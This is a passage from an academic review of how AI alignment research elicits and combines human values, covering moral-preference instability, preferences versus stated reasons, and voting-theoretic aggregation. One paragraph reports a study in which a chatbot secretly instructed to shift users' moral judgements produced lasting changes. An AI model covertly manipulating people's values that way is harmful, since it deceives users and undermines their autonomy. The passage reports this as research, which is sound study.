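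For each repeated case, the researchers counted how often each person departed from their usual choice. On average, people did so 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent in the two cases where seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent where the features conflicted more.

Participants saw each case between six and ten times. If they had answered by tossing a coin, one answer would usually have come up more often by chance, and they would have given the other about 34–38% of the time. The 20% rate in the hardest cases is more than half of that. A survey that asked about one of these cases once would have about a one in five chance of recording the answer the person usually rejects.

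An earlier, smaller study had similar results. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) questioned people in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and analysed 52 participants in the larger of two experiments. These participants departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time in three clear cases, but 12–14% of the time in three contested ones. Only five never changed their answer in any of the six cases.

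Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a model to each session and used it to predict the person's choice between every pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with a stranger, because each model in the same-person comparison used only one session, while the models of different people used all of their sessions, and models based on less data are more erratic. Even when the researchers simulated someone who followed fixed rules perfectly, the models from separate sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs.

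Carelessness doesn't obviously explain the changes. In one contested case, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. In both studies, answers also varied more when the two patients scored similarly on a person's estimated weights, which suggests that many switches were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues add that some participants may have been indifferent, so they could pick either patient on different days without any change in their values.

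People's moral judgments are also unstable on subjects other than kidneys. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people three times, 6–8 days apart, about dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice some people to save others. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8–20% of those participants switched sides. People also change their preferences when comparing answers from language models. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 such comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. When their initial preference was only slight, they preferred the same answer in 17 of 29 comparisons.

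### How much this matters to a machine

Keswani and colleagues measured how steady each person's answers were and how closely models fitted to that person's different sessions agreed with each other. They then trained other models to predict people's choices. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people below the median on both measures than for the 147 people above it on both. For a language model trained on everybody's answers together, the difference was 5 points.

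Some of this gap is unavoidable. If a person picks one patient 80% of the time and the other 20%, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong one time in five. The researchers had also grouped people by how much their answers varied, so a gap was almost certain. More worryingly, predictions for the unstable group got worse over time in three of four tests. Random variation at a steady rate would not make a model less accurate over time, so the way these people decided was probably changing.

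For a public policy, individual wavering may largely cancel out. Suppose 60% of people usually favour patient A, and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time. A would receive

0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 57%

of the choices. A still wins, although the gap between the Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 0.41 to 0.29. In the original kidney-exchange study, participants judged each pair only once, but the matches depended mostly on the order of the patients, which errors of this kind would leave alone.

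Errors that lean in one direction do not cancel out when ratings are combined. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two collections of human ratings of the kind used to train language models. In one, the same person rated an identical exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the other, people rated how harmful various requests were. The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

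Part of this pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, a developer who removed erratic raters from this collection would end up with stricter judgements of harm, perhaps unintentionally.

### Changing one's mind while explaining

Interviews can sometimes catch a change of view as it happens, while surveys record only that an answer has changed. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to explain how they would allocate kidneys. While giving their reasons, four changed their minds about whether a feature of the patient should count. One had said that a patient's ability to work after the transplant was irrelevant, but began to treat it as a sign of future quality of life when comparing two patients. Two others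 revised their views on dependents when the interviewer asked why dependents mattered.

These people seem to have learned something about their own priorities, like the food-donation volunteer who decided that an organisation's size should not matter. But the interviews do not show how long the new views lasted, or whether people would have reached them without an interviewer's questions. Some evidence also suggests that reasoning explains few of the switches in surveys. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared several kinds of moral judgement and could not easily attribute the changes to people reasoning their way to a new view.

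### One switch with several explanations

In their survey study, Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate moral change from noise. A legitimate change might come from adopting a new value or thinking a case through. Noise comes from morally irrelevant causes, such as tiredness or a lapse of attention. They argue that an AI system should ideally follow legitimate changes and ignore noise.

One of their repeated cases shows how hard this is. The patients differed in four ways and were identical on the other four features.

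| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent children | 0 | 3 |
| Weight | Obese | Normal |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 0 | 1 |
| Past violent crimes | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a participant called Nadia sees this case ten times over five sessions. She chooses B the first five times and A the last five. This would be a moral change if she thought mainly of the three children at first, then considered the victims of the crimes and concluded that a violent record should count.

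She may also have got tired of the survey. Weighing eight features is hard work, so by the third session she may have been looking only at the criminal records, which are quick to compare. Or, after reading about criminal records in well over a hundred comparisons, she may have assumed that the researchers considered them important. Her ten answers are consistent with all of these explanations.

Her answers are evidence against pure chance. If she had tossed a coin and got five of each answer, only two of the 252 possible orders would have a single switch. But a model fitted to her answers would give crimes more weight in the later sessions whether she had learned, grown tired or followed a hint. The weight measures how strongly crimes influenced her choices, which is the same in all three cases.

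Keswani and colleagues found that participants with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. These participants may have been saving effort, which would make their earlier answers a better guide for a designer, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make the later ones better. The researchers conclude that it is hard to tell from records of choices, even over several sessions, why an individual changed.

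### Which answer should a designer use?

A designer who has to model Nadia anyway could start with her first answers, because she gave them before the survey could tire her or influence her view of what should matter. But most people have never had to decide who gets a kidney, so a first answer may reflect little thought. If Nadia did learn something, a system based on her first answers would apply a view she has given up.

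Using a person's latest answers fits how we usually treat people who change their minds. A new will, for example, replaces the old one. Some training methods already give recent choices more weight. But the latest answer is also the most likely to be affected by boredom and influence, and a new view can last even if the person didn't reason their way to it.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people discuss examples of wrongdoing with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgements. When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings of immorality fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of examples discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, so they probably did not notice the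 attempt to persuade them. The persuasive chatbot usually pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues say their further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation.

Averaging works well if Nadia is only wavering. Suppose she favours B 80% of the time throughout and her answers are independent. A single answer will be wrong 20% of the time, but the majority of three will be wrong about 10% of the time and the majority of five about 6%. Averaging works badly if she has changed her mind, because a model that pooled all her sessions would give violent crimes about half the weight she now thinks they deserve, a weight she has never thought right.

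The designer could also show Nadia both answers and ask which she stands by after thinking about it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds on the idea that people form preferences in new situations by reflecting. An answer she gives after considering the reasons on each side has a better claim to be hers than a quick click, and is closer to what Gabriel calls an informed preference.

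But whoever prompts the reflection influences where it leads. A question about the victims would draw Nadia towards A, and one about the children towards B. People who are less used to defending their opinions might also go along with whatever answer the prompt seems to suggest. Nadia may still find the patients equally deserving after reflecting. In that case, the designer should record the tie instead of making her choose.

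The pattern of a person's answers can help a designer decide which method to use. If someone switches back and forth, averaging their answers is reasonable. If someone switched once and kept the new answer, the designer has reason to ask why. Neither is necessary when nearly everyone gives the same clear answer each time. Boerstler and colleagues accept that a single survey is enough in such cases, or when 80–90% stability is acceptable. But they think policies on matters as serious as kidney allocation should not rest on studies that never test whether answers change.

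### Separating learning from fatigue and influence

To find out why people like Nadia change, researchers would have to vary each possible cause separately and randomly assign participants to the different versions.

| Possible cause | What to vary | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Whether people get balanced information and time to think between sessions | The new view applies to unfamiliar cases, and people still endorse it when shown their old answers |
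| Fatigue | The number of comparisons in a session | Switches are more common late in long sessions and disappear after a rest |
| Influence of the question | The wording, the order and how often each feature appears | Groups that saw different versions move in different directions |

Each test has a weakness that the others help to cover. A two-day rest might not remove boredom with the whole study. A group that answered only at the beginning and the end would show how much people change without the questions in between. Some participants should also explain their answers, since only an explanation could reveal that Nadia had thought about the victims. But asking for reasons may change people's minds, as it did in the interviews, so a comparable group should answer without explaining.

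The study would also have to last longer. In the survey by Keswani and colleagues, people who finished all five sessions took part for about eight days on average. That is long enough to detect wavering, but too short to observe how someone's view of kidney allocation changes after a relative joins the waiting list.

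## Should a system learn from choices or from reasons?

Nadia's ten answers could not show whether she had thought about the victims of the crimes or had only grown tired, but she could have told researchers which in a sentence. Researchers rarely ask people for their reasons. Smart and colleagues found that 90% of the alignment papers they read treat values as measurable, most often by finding out what people prefer.

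*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a preference can leave out the reason behind it. Someone wrote to a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply apologised for not speaking the language and asked for the question in English. A longer reply picked out the two nonsense words and asked what they meant. A rater preferred the longer reply because of its tone, writing that the first seemed a little snarky and the second more open. Without that explanation, the obvious guess would be that the rater preferred the extra detail. A system that had learned to favour detail would go wrong when choosing between a short, friendly reply and a long, dismissive one.

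Choices have practical advantages. They take seconds to collect, and the Bradley–Terry model turns them into scores. Explanations take longer, and people may invent them after choosing. A recruiter who rejects an applicant for being old might say that the applicant lacked energy. That explanation would hide the bias, but comparing enough of the recruiter's decisions could reveal it. Even an honest explanation is in ordinary language, which a person or a program has to interpret.

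### The case against preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject all three claims of the view they call *preferentism*: that preferences adequately represent values, that rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI systems should do the same on people's behalf.

Their main argument is that a preference contains too little information, because it ranks one option above another without indicating why. Philosophers call such concepts *thin*, in contrast to *thick* ones such as "honest" or "cruel", which describe an action as well as judging it. People usually work out their preferences from thick concepts, so a system that learns only the resulting ranking will struggle to predict what they would endorse when the options are new.

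A reward function that scores each moment separately also cannot easily represent keeping a promise, because whether an act keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier. Representing values with a single score requires that people can always weigh their values against each other, which Chang denies.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where possible, and then decides. Nadia might judge the two patients first by the needs of their children and then by their past crimes. Such a model could represent a change in how much weight she gave their crimes without treating it as a change in what she thought of those crimes.

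One proposal is to align each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with choices or reasons as such. The people affected would negotiate these standards. On this view, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains, a rater who compares two answers is judging which better meets the criteria for answers of that kind, not expressing a personal wish. *Position* (2026) also rejects preferentism but objects to this remedy, because people with unacceptable values could negotiate unacceptable standards. It calls for a minimum standard that no negotiation can override.

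### The case for preferences

Economists have long used preferences as a guide to welfare, reasoning that people's lives generally go better when they get what they want. Li (2026) sets out this argument in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, along with the usual objections that people may be misinformed or may have learned to want little. A defender of this approach can accept both objections and still doubt that a machine, or its designer, would do better by second-guessing people. Adults do not normally owe anyone a justification for what they want, and a system that served only people who could explain their preferences would favour the articulate.

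People may be unable to give a reason for some of their choices. In a study of moral dilemmas described below, two of the nine participants said they relied on intuition in hard cases, and one of them called it "vibes". Psychologists have also documented a gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. Li treats this gap as a problem for preferentism, since behaviour may not match values, but it is equally a problem for anyone who relies on what people say.

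Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that reward and utility functions are useful because they are compact. A complete list of someone's preferences would be enormous and would not help in a new situation. They also acknowledge theories that reasons seldom cause our actions and mostly justify them afterwards. They reply that a system still needs these justifications if it is meant to act on a basis that people can defend. This reply works for someone who acts from habit and later finds a good reason, but not for the recruiter, whose stated reason is an excuse.

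### CoVal: criteria from a thousand people

OpenAI has collected choices and reasons together. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each up to 20 invented questions to a chatbot, all on subjects where values matter. For each question, participants ranked four possible answers. They then rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate criteria of their own.

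The researchers used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, and released the remaining 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria as CoVal-full. They also used language models, with human review, to produce CoVal-core, which merges similar criteria and keeps up to four popular, compatible ones for each prompt.

In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets adds

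average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

to the answer's score, which the researchers then divide by the highest achievable score. A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average adds 5 × 2 = 10. One that a single person wrote and rated at 10 also adds 10, although nobody else ever saw it. The core version simply counts the share of criteria that an answer meets.

To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank answers to 140 of the prompts. Each person saw three answers to a prompt: the original crowd's favorite, a rewrite that incorporated some of the criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. People preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers averaged the rankings for each prompt, the full scores matched the resulting order on 75% of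 pairs and the core scores on 76%.

The two results differ partly because people disagree. Suppose 62% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the score also ranks A higher. The score then matches the group's overall ranking perfectly but only 62% of individual choices, which is the most any single score could match. The 60% result is therefore not as poor as it looks, and the 75% result leaves out a good deal of disagreement.

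The results on the original answers are more puzzling, because the scores agreed with the crowd on only 61% of pairs for the full version and 58% for the core, even though the criteria came from the people who had just ranked those answers. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two studies directly, because the answers differed. But the original answers had a wider range of scores, which should have made them easier to order. The rewriting may partly explain the difference. If people tended to like the rewritten answers, and those answers also met more criteria, the scores would agree with the crowd without capturing what people originally disagreed about.

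### What the four-item core leaves out

One prompt is about whether universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help the US economy. The full published list has 13 criteria, which the table groups by what seems to have happened to them.

| Criteria in the full list | Criterion in the core |
|---|---|
| Give both sides so that users can decide; give both sides in order to reach a conclusion; do not take a one-sided stance; stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming | Give thorough pros and cons so that users can form their own conclusion |
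| Use data from trials and studies; use research from other countries; give examples of where it has existed; discuss the strengths and weaknesses of past policies | Cite statistics and evidence from trials and studies, including international ones |
| Take seriously the possibility that people would work less; consider a payment that prevents starvation but does not cover all bills | Discuss effects on work, including how subsistence-level payments can preserve incentives |
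| Do not hint that poorer people are lazy | Do not imply that poorer people are lazy |
| Explain how and why the idea arose; leave out moral and policy outcomes unrelated to the economy | None |

The core is easier to use, since an answer that met all 13 criteria would be very long. But it removes a disagreement about neutrality. One participant wanted the chatbot to take a side if the evidence was overwhelming, whereas the core always leaves the conclusion to the user. It also changes a reason. Someone had proposed a payment that would keep people from starving while leaving them an incentive to work, but the core keeps only the incentive.

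These losses hardly affect the scores. The full and core versions rank about 90% of pairs of answers the same way, so a developer who looked only at predictive accuracy could conclude that the core version had lost almost nothing.

Written criteria do let people remove a standard they dispute and check whether the result changes, which rankings alone would not allow. In another prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5-Thinking met all four core criteria and GPT-5-Chat met two. One that GPT-5-Chat missed was encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. If someone who thinks a chatbot should not promote this deleted the criterion, the scores would be three out of three and two out of three, so GPT-5-Thinking would still lead.

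### Principles from raters' reasons

Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, turns people's reasons into a constitution, a written set of principles that developers can use to train a language model. An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, uses a language model to infer principles that would explain people's choices. Grounded Constitutional AI starts from a public collection of comparisons in which raters explained their choices. A language model rewrites each explanation as a general principle, software groups similar principles, and the language model summarises the most typical ones in each group. The researchers then keep the principles that best predict the raters' choices.

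Raters mostly explain what was wrong with the answers in front of them, so they rarely mention dangers that current models already avoid. Bell and colleagues therefore took five of their ten principles from another survey, in which people described how AI should behave in general.

In a survey of 51 people, 41 preferred the new constitution for their own use and 10 preferred the one inferred from choices alone. For governing AI across the United States, 40 preferred the new constitution and 10 the other, with one tie. The researchers also trained a small language model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its responses, compared with 37% for the other model.

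The general statements are more likely than the raters' reasons to explain why people preferred the new constitution. All 70 survey comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured it. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the general statements but only 0.7% of the raters' explanations, and words related to safety showed a similar gap. When another 50 people judged principles one at a time, they agreed about equally with those from each constitution. A fairer test would leave out the general statements and compare principles inferred from choices with principles drawn from the reasons for those choices.

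### A reward model built through conversation

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a system that learns what one person means by a value, using a method called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. In the first study, 21 people taught the system what counts as respectful behaviour in a simple game where four characters own neighbouring orchards.

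1. The system picks a few varied clips of one character's behaviour, and the person explains in one to three sentences whether each is respectful.
2. A language model guesses which features matter to the person, such as staying in one's own orchard, and suggests others, such as picking up rubbish.
3. The person accepts or rejects these ideas and can revise the earlier explanations.
4. The system asks about the clips it is least certain how to classify.
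5. The language model uses the whole conversation to judge new clips. Its verdicts serve as the reward.

A second study, with nine people, used dilemmas about self-driving cars from the Moral Machine. After the conversations, each participant in both studies judged 50 cases. The researchers used 30 of each person's answers to train ordinary neural networks and the other 20 to test every method. In the table, guessing would score 50%.

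| Method | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without the reflective conversation | 59% | 53% |
| Explanations with the reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Network trained on the person's own 30 answers | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's answers | 48% | 77% |

The conversation did better on respect with only four example clips per person. Participants defined respect using 12 different features between them, and only two people used the same set, so pooling their answers didn't help. People agreed more on the driving dilemmas, and the researchers gave the networks a ready-made description of each case in 26 numbers. When the networks were given pictures instead, those trained on one person's answers scored only 67%, about the same as the conversation.

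This comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons, because the language model started with a great deal of knowledge about manners and orchards, while the networks started with none. Several participants also said that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. They judged the test cases after the conversation, so a method that used only their earlier explanations was partly relying on a definition they had given up.

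*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a later account of the same system, presents this kind of change as a benefit. But Kanwal and Tran warn that a system that satisfies people's expressed preferences may be respecting those people or shaping what they want, and their satisfaction doesn't show which. If a model suggested picking up rubbish to every user, more people might come to consider the act respectful.

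### The moral graph

In the next method, people say which values they hold and which they consider wiser. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values more narrowly than usual, as things people attend to when choosing because attending to them is part of living well. For example, if you are choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, looking for one that allows an intimate conversation reflects a value, while checking that it is open is only a practical matter.

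Five hundred people, representative of Americans in age, sex and politics, each picked one of three difficult questions put to a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should attend to in its answer, drawing on the participant's own past choices or people they admired. It then summarised each person's value on a card, which they could edit.

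Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. For example, participants thought it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of viewpoints.

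To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. If people judge value B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, then C also gains from the support for B. The value "informed autonomy" was the most common among participants who had considered or had an abortion. It rose in the PageRank results as more people took part but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing experts in advance, though it is only one case.

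About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had been placed fairly. These figures measure satisfaction with the process. The researchers had not trained a model on the graph, so they could not say whether people would like such a model's answers. Participants endorsed cards written for other questions as often as cards written for their own, about 38% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this to mean that the values generalise, but the cards may have been hard to disagree with.

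The interviews may also have produced agreement by changing the subject. Someone who began with "Abortion is murder" had to describe what they pay attention to when making their own choices, and could end up with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience. They may well value that, but their opening statement was a moral principle about abortion, which the graph cannot represent.

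### Do reasons predict new choices better?

Only the study by Blair and colleagues comes close to answering this question, and its two halves suggest opposite answers. Hitzig and colleagues collected rankings as well as criteria but did not report how well a model trained on the rankings alone would have predicted new rankings. Bell and colleagues asked people which constitution they liked, a different question. In the Pittsburgh food-donation project, models learned from participants' comparisons predicted their new answers slightly better than the rules participants wrote themselves.

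Reasons probably help most when there are few examples and people mean different things by the same word. Choices probably work better when there are many examples and someone has already identified the relevant features. But the studies are small, and none tested both methods with the same people, software and amount of time.

### Do language models distort the reasons they summarise?

When a language model turns what a person says into principles, it sometimes leaves something out. Bell and colleagues give an example in which a person asks an AI to be friendly, never show anything vile or unethical, remember past conversations and always be respectful. The model's version has three principles and omits respect. The wish to keep people from starving disappeared in much the same way in the basic income example. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and the published examples may not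 be typical.

A simple safeguard is to show people the summary and ask them to correct it, as was done in the moral graph's interviews and the conversations about respect. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the people whose words went into their constitution never saw its principles, and they want those people to discuss and ratify any constitution before developers use it. Approval still doesn't prove that a summary is accurate, because participants can approve one that sounds better than what they said.

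### A test that could decide

A direct test would randomly assign people to two groups with equal time. One group would make as many choices as it could. The other would make fewer choices but explain each one, and half of its members would also correct a language model's summary of their reasons. The same model would then predict the choices everyone made in new cases a week later. For part of the explaining group, the researchers would secretly replace each person's explanations with a stranger's. If the predictions were just as accurate with a stranger's explanations, people's own reasons would have added no useful information to what the model already had.

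A system that had learned the wrong reason could still score well on familiar cases. The new cases would therefore have to separate explanations that usually go together, such as warmth and length, for example by comparing a short, warm reply with a long, curt one.

When the two methods disagreed about a case, the researchers could also ask the person which verdict they stood by after thinking it over. People might side with their stated reasons even if their past choices better predicted what they would choose. One participant in the food-donation project chose his own written rules over a model that predicted his answers better.

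## How should conflicting values be combined?

Knowing exactly what each person values, and why, doesn't settle what an AI system should do when people disagree. Some researchers look for the compromise closest to everyone's values. Others object that such a compromise can repeatedly override the same minority, so they want a rule that protects people with unusual views. Still others doubt that values should be merged at all when disagreement persists, and would let groups keep separate standards or have the system offer several answers.

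### Forty million answers about self-driving cars

On the Moral Machine website, visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors: the characters' species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to save them.

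Visitors answered 13 dilemmas in a session. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested the first six factors, with two dilemmas for each, while the remaining three factors varied at random. This design let the researchers estimate each factor's effect separately. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones. Visitors also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about themselves, and none of the traits examined, such as gender, income or politics, reversed any of the nine preferences.

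The strength of the preferences varied more between countries. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. It had a stronger preference for the young, women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

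### A model that votes for each person

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used data from the website to build a system that could choose between any set of options. It works in four steps:

1. Visitors compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers had 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or about 14 each.
2. A computer estimates how much weight each visitor gives to each of 23 features, such as the number of girls in a group. The method resembles the Bradley–Terry model but uses a slightly different curve.
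3. The computer averages everyone's weights to make one summary model, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models.
4. When a new dilemma arises, the summary model predicts how the population would rank the options, and a voting rule picks the winner.

The researchers prove that the choice of voting rule in the last step hardly matters. Any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support will accept the option with the highest average score. But this is true only because the third step has already averaged the weights of 1.3 million people into one model, so the decision to average matters more than the voting rule.

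On 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how little the averaging changed the result, not agreement with real people, since nobody knows how the 1.3 million visitors would have voted on the test dilemmas. In a simulation with 20 voters, individual models that had each learned from 30 comparisons led to the right winner only 84.3% of the time. The real visitors made about 14 comparisons each, which Noothigattu and colleagues accept may be too few for accurate individual models. They point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that people's weights follow a common pattern, which lets everyone's answers help estimate each person's weights.

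The objections to using such a system as policy are stronger. The visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. One country supplied 448,125 of them and another only 101, so an average over visitors mostly reflects the countries where the website was popular. The dilemmas also gave each character's age and fate with a certainty that a real car could not have. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as a definitive account of what society prefers.

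Even a perfect survey would not settle whether a car may use age to choose whom to spare. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said in 2017 that it may not, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest in the data. Awad and colleagues think a government that takes the commission's position should be ready to explain it when a car kills a child, but they do not conclude that the commission should defer to public preference. Noothigattu and colleagues would use their system only when no technical or legal solution remained, and they hope to add ethical principles to it over time.

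### Arrow's theorem and the Borda count

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three people rank three options. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to another by a majority.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is not just a defect of majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

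- If everyone ranks A above B, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.
- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

The theorem still allows for fair collective decisions, and for some methods to be better than others. Majority voting works well with two options. It also avoids circles when the options lie along a line, such as speed limits from low to high, and each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite. The theorem covers only methods based on rankings alone. A method that also uses how strongly people feel can escape it, but someone then has to compare the strength of different people's feelings. If we use only rankings, we have to give up one of the theorem's conditions.

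Under the Borda count, which WeBuildAI used to combine its participants' models, removing other options can change which of two options ranks higher, even if no voter changes their mind about those two. With five options, each voter gives four points to their favourite, three to the next, and so on down to zero. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which half the voters rank five options X, U, V, Y, W and the other half Y, W, X, U, V. Taking one voter from each half, X gets 4 + 2 = 6 points and Y gets 1 + 4 = 5, so X wins. If U and V drop out, Y gets 1 + 2 = 3 points and X gets 2 + 0 = 2, so Y wins. A food pantry could lose a donation in the same way because two other pantries were closed.

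### Reward models as voting systems

Developers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons are also combining those people's preferences, even if they don't think of it as a vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the resulting scores rank options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model adjusts the scores until each option's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. In the worked example from the kidney study, patient a beat b 63 times and c 72 times, for 135 wins in total. The fitted strengths predicted 64 and 71 wins, also a total of 135. An option's score therefore depends on how often it wins, as in a Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the options, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score, but real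 training meets these conditions only roughly.

Counting how often each answer is preferred ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US aid for students from poorer families. Suppose leaving it out benefits 80% of users by 1 unit each and harms the other 20% by 10 units each. Mentioning the grant is better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user. But the answer without it wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher.

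More comparisons would not fix this, because the researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Raters also have a reason to misreport under a Borda count, since they could help their favourite answer by ranking its closest rival lower than they think it deserves.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, so that a developer can see where raters probably disagreed. They tested it on comparisons that mixed two goals, being helpful and avoiding harm. When prompts were designed to provoke a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The new model did so 13% of the time when it scored each answer by the low end of its range, and it was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. This cautious approach protects people who strongly object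 to an answer, but it could let a few of them block answers that most people need.

### Three compromises between five people

Suppose five people share a self-driving taxi and each says how much weight, from 0 to 1, it should give to safety as opposed to speed. Four say 0.2 and one says 0.9. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, offer a general method for such cases. It finds the compromise r that makes this sum as small as possible:

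w₁|r₁ − r|ᵖ + w₂|r₂ − r|ᵖ + …

Here r₁ is the first person's answer, w₁ is that person's influence, and p determines how much large disagreements count. With p = 1, the method minimises the total distance between the compromise and people's answers, an approach the researchers call utilitarian. With p = 2, it gives the ordinary average. As p grows towards infinity, only the person furthest from the compromise matters, which they call egalitarian. The last column of the table shows the result if the fifth person exaggerates and says 1.0.

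| Rule | Compromise | Fifth person's distance from it | Compromise if the fifth person says 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total distance (p = 1) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Average (p = 2) | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Smallest largest distance (p = ∞) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The first rule ignores the fifth person, who therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. The last rule does the most for the fifth person but is also the easiest to exploit, a danger Liscio and colleagues point out. It would also protect an extremist as much as a vulnerable person.

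None of the rules depends on why the fifth person wants more safety. Utilitarians normally add up people's well-being, not the distance between the chosen weight and the one each person named. If the fifth person has brittle bones, so that a crash would hurt them far more than anyone else, a traditional utilitarian might choose a weight well above 0.2.

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied their method to survey data from 34 European countries. They used the share of people who consider religion important to measure how strongly each country prefers religiosity to permissiveness. A result above 0.5 means the country ranks religiosity first.

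| | Every country counts equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (p = 1) | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| Egalitarian (p = ∞) | 0.580 | 0.580 |

The order of the two values therefore depends on the settings. The egalitarian result is the midpoint between Georgia, at 0.94, and the Czech Republic, at 0.22. The other 32 countries and population size don't affect it, though some readers may expect an egalitarian rule to count people equally.

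### Giving a minority its share

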